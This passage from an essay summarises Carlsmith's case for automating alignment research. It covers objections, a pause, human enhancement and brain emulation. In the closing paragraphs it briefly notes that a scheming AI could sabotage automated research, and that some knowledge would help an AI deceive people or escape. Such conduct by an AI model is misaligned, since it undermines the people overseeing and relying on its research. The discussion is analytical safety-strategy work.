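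A third objection is that building agents for safety research will speed up capability research. Carlsmith has three replies. People can focus on using AI labour well once it exists instead of making it arrive sooner. Speeding up some applications is worthwhile if they help safety a lot and capabilities little. And companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety-motivated work adds little to capability progress.

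The third reply is persuasive for safety spending on average. Even on a high estimate, the world spends little more than 1 percent as much on safety as on capabilities. If every dollar spent on safety advanced capabilities as much as a dollar that a company spends on capabilities directly, safety spending would shorten a year of progress by less than five days. But some discoveries advance capabilities far more per dollar than the average. Alignment researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which then made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. A safety team that found a way to train AI to judge research well might have a similar effect, because good judgement is one of the things AI still lacks for capability research. Such a team should think carefully before publishing, even if most safety teams need not.

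Work on automation might also distract people from slowing AI down. Carlsmith doesn't try to calculate the right balance, but thinks automation deserves at least a substantial share of the effort. The two compete for money and talented people, but a funder who cares about both could start with research that serves both, such as tests that governments would accept as evidence of danger.

The last worry is that delegating work would leave people less able to understand or control AI, even if the AI behaved well. Carlsmith worries about this a bit, but expects the benefits to outweigh this loss if the AI is behaving broadly as people intend. However, people who have stopped following the research would struggle to tell whether the AI is still behaving that way. This is a reason to keep some people doing alignment research themselves after agents can do it faster.

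### Alternatives to automation

Carlsmith compares automating alignment research with four alternatives: alignment turning out to be easy, long timelines, a sustained global pause and enhanced human researchers. Nobody has much control over how hard alignment is or how soon dangerous AI would arrive by default.

Long timelines look less likely than they did when Carlsmith wrote in 2025. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Alignment may still be easy, but that possibility gives little guidance about what to fund, because most sensible plans would then succeed.

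A sustained global pause would let human researchers continue at their own pace and might allow time to enhance human abilities. The extreme version is to give up on superintelligence altogether. A pause is highly feasible in principle, since people could choose it, but hard to achieve in practice, mainly for political reasons. Researchers could still automate alignment research during a pause, using AI systems that people already know how to control.

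Enhanced human researchers would probably have human values by default, which is a large advantage over AI. But most ways of enhancing people are slow. A child born in 2028 with genetic advantages would probably not do original research before about 2050, so even Plan A's ten-year slowdown would be far too short. Brain implants for adults might come sooner, but researchers with implants would still think at roughly human speed, and nobody could copy them.

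When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one reader argued in the discussion that the world should use the extra time from a long pause for human enhancement. The reader suggested that if everyone's IQ were 45 points (3 standard deviations) lower, the world might never notice the danger of superintelligence, and that a world 45 points above ours might see options that nobody has thought of. A member of the project replied that raising the whole world's intelligence that much would almost certainly take more than 30 years and probably more than 60. A small group of enhanced people could appear earlier, but some of them might use their abilities to build superintelligence faster.

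The reader's thought experiment supports enhancing people as a goal for a very long pause. It does not help anyone who expects to have only a few months or years, and the reply shows that enhanced people would not automatically be more cautious.

Whole brain emulation, which means running copies of human brains on computers, could avoid the delay. Carlsmith knows of no other form of enhanced human labour that would be both fast and easy to copy. People could ask AI to help develop this technology rather than to solve alignment. This work would require less thinking about human psychology, game theory and computer security, which would help an AI deceive people or escape. Scientists could probably also check it more easily than conceptual alignment research.

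This would still be automated research, and a scheming AI could sabotage it. Nobody knows how long the research would take, and Carlsmith expects that most versions would require developers to hold back their most capable AI in the meantime. Once the technology worked, somebody would have to decide whose brains to copy and what rights the copies would have. The first accurate emulations would be no wiser than the people they came from, so their main advantage would be extra research time. A hundred copies of a good researcher, each running ten times as fast as a person, would do a thousand researcher-years of work in a year. That is five times what *AI 2040* projects under Plan D and a thousandth of what it projects under Plan A.
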